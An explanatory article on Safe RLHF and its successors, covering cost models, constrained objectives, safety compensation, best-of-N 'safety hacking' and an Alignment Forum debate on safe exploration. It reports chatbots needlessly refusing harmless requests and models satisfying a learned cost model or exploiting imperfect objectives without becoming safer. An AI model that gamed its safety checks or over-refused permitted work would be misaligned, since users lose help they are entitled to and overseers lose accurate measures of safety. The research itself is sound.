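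A single overall preference between two responses mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where a safe response posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

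The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model C. Rankings alone cannot support a cost limit, because they determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the rankings the same but could push the average over the limit. The safety labels fix the zero point. If response A is more harmful than response B, the cost model minimises

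−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes A's cost above B's. The others push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. In the third round of training, the cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety label on 86% of test responses, so about one response in seven had a cost with the wrong sign.

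### The constrained objective

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt and y is the chatbot's response. (They write the limit with the opposite sign.) They solved this problem with PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the multiplier's update as

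ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ (E[C] − d).

This rule keeps λ above zero, but λ changes slowly when it is small. With α = 0.1 and an excess cost of 2, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 to only 0.102.

A chatbot starts this training in a much better position than a walking robot. Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, which could already follow instructions, so it did not have to learn its task while the multiplier was rising. Doggo did, which is probably part of why it struggled. A feasible policy is also easy to find, since a model that refuses every request should have a low cost. The intermediate policies do not all have to be safe, because only the researchers and crowdworkers see harmful responses during training.

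### Three rounds of training

In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current chatbot and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the chatbot's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons with Alpaca-7B. The test prompts covered the same 14 categories as the training prompts, and some came from the same attacks. Some of the gain in helpfulness did not come from the constraint, since ordinary RLHF with a single overall preference also made the chatbot much more helpful, but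 it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

Dai and colleagues also tried a fixed weighting, with the reward R − νC and seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the results. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two goals better than the other weights did, but gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

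In theory, one fixed weight should have been enough. RLHF normally includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀, and the best policy for a given ν is then unique:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp( (R(x, y) − νC(x, y)) / β ).

This problem has no tie like the one between the robot's two routes, so setting ν to the optimal multiplier would give the constrained optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage therefore probably came from adjusting the weight during training or from the gaps between the seven weights.

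### Harm hidden by the average

In robotics, costs are usually 0 or 1, so a safe step adds nothing to the total. A learned cost can be negative, which lets a very safe response offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second response is still unsafe.

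They tested this with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(0, C), so the two responses in the example count as 0 and 5. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Peng and colleagues then compared several methods, all starting from Alpaca-7B. SACPO trains the model directly on pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of responses that Safe RLHF's cost model and GPT-4 each classified as safe, on different sets of prompts.

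| Training method | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Even Alpaca-7B scored lower in the GPT-4 column, so GPT-4's prompts were harder or its standard was stricter. But the two judges also ranked the methods differently. Safe RLHF was safer than SACPO according to the cost model, the kind of model it had trained against, but less safe according to GPT-4. Safe RLHF may have partly learned to satisfy the cost model without becoming safer. RePO also trained against the cost model and came first with both judges, so such training does not always produce this gap.

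*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level. Suppose the reference model's two responses have costs of −1 and 1. A model with costs of −10 and 5 has a lower average but breaks the constraint, because half of its responses have costs above 1 and none of the reference model's do.

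Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by requiring the safety constraint to hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot generates a response. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the 2023 formulation, treating it as the standard constrained objective for RLHF, and reuses a cost model from the Safe RLHF project.

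### Errors in the learned cost

A guarantee about a learned cost is useful only if the cost measures harm accurately. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a user wanted sensitive information from government databases, and the chatbot refused, calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical", but the cost model rated the refusal unsafe.

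They also checked 1,000 responses from a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe. Their own cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The figure of 94 is hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues, in which a Safe RLHF cost model classified about 91% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The prompts differed, and the two groups may also have used different versions or cut-offs.

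Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula. They argue that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero because five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. That can happen if each label counts once, but the formula that Dai and colleagues give counts both responses' labels in every comparison. Suppose the most harmful of several safe responses has a cost of zero. In each comparison with a safer response, the comparison term raises its cost with a gradient of less than 1/2, while the label term lowers it with a gradient of 1/2, so the cost settles below zero. The errors therefore more likely come from inconsistent judgements or the network's limited accuracy.

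As an alternative to Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues train the cost model as a safe-or-unsafe classifier and replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit. Their method won 59% of human comparisons against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier's score worked much less well as a cost than their own model. Because Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model, its data and the penalty together, their comparison does not show which kind of cost is better.

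Even rare errors by a safety check can matter if an algorithm searches for high reward among the responses that pass it. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) generated up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They discarded the responses that a safety model rejected and kept the one with the highest score from a Safe RLHF reward model. A separate classifier labeled 9.1% of the passing responses unsafe when one response was generated per prompt, and 13.4% of the selected responses unsafe when 256 were generated.

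A larger sample was more likely to include a safe response, but an unsafe one often scored higher. In theory, even rare errors in the check can make selecting an unsafe response almost certain when the sample is large. If each response has a 1% chance of being unsafe and also both passing the check and outscoring every possible safe response, the chance of selecting an unsafe one is at least 63% with 100 responses and 99% with 500.

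When Wachi and colleagues used a different reward model, the unsafe share with 256 responses was only 6.8%. The way Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements may partly explain this difference. Their reward model was trained on rankings that deliberately ignored harm, so it can give a high score to a detailed answer to a harmful request, which the safety check then has to catch. Wachi and colleagues studied how to select among finished responses, not training, but reinforcement learning also favours responses that score well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in small grid worlds, likewise concludes that exploiting an imperfect objective is "a structural consequence" of optimising it with capable models.

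### Refusing too much

A chatbot can keep its cost low by refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can cause such refusals, especially when a prompt contains alarming words. A limit on average cost does not prevent this. Only the reward for helpfulness discourages needless refusals, and a cost model that reacts to keywords would encourage them.

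Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report that training models to reason before they answer only partly solves the problem. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models' reasoning rarely explored anything unsafe. When it did, the final answer also tended to be less safe. Kim and Kumar argue that a model has to consider the harmful reading of an ambiguous request to distinguish it from the harmless one.

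They therefore rewarded a small model for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and for a safe final answer. When both rewards applied to the whole output, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. Applying each reward only to its own part of the output solved this. The resulting model had the best balance between staying safe and avoiding unnecessary refusals among the models of its size that they tested. This method has no cost limit, so it is an alternative to a CMDP rather than a way to solve one.

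### What safe exploration is for

Safe RLHF uses a constraint to specify how the finished chatbot should behave, whereas Safety Gym also measures accidents during training. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed the goals of research like Safety Gym.

Shah said that machine learning researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean that an agent avoids accidental mistakes, and that alignment researchers should not give the term a second meaning. In Shah's view, this definition depends on the judgement of an engineer outside the system, so it does not suit powerful AI systems. It works for current projects, such as training a self-driving car without any collisions, where engineers can use their own knowledge to guide the training.

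Hubinger objected that "accident" is ambiguous. It could mean any failure the engineers didn't intend, which covers most of AI safety, or a model's failure to achieve its own goal, which is a matter of capability rather than safety. Hubinger preferred to define safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes. Within an episode, an agent has a reason to gather information that will help it earn more reward before the episode ends. To make it gather information for later episodes, designers have to add an incentive, which can conflict with earning reward in the current episode and, in a real car, could cause a crash.

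Shah asked for a case where the two definitions would differ. Hubinger did not give one because the idea of an accidental mistake still seemed too unclear. Hubinger added that constraints are part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, constrained optimisation is mainly a way to specify what people want, although it also helps with safe exploration if it limits what the agent tries during training.

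Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, largely agreed with the discussion but expected accidents to become hard to distinguish from other unwanted behaviour. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but engineers also want to avoid movements that merely wear out the arm. Aray joked that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times, and suggested that, for now, methods that learn from less experience probably also explore more safely.

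Hubinger's description of constraints fits Safe RLHF well, because the cost limit specifies what the finished chatbot should do, and harmful outputs during training don't injure anyone. Shah's definition fits the four-legged robot that learned to walk without falling, since a fall during training could have damaged it.
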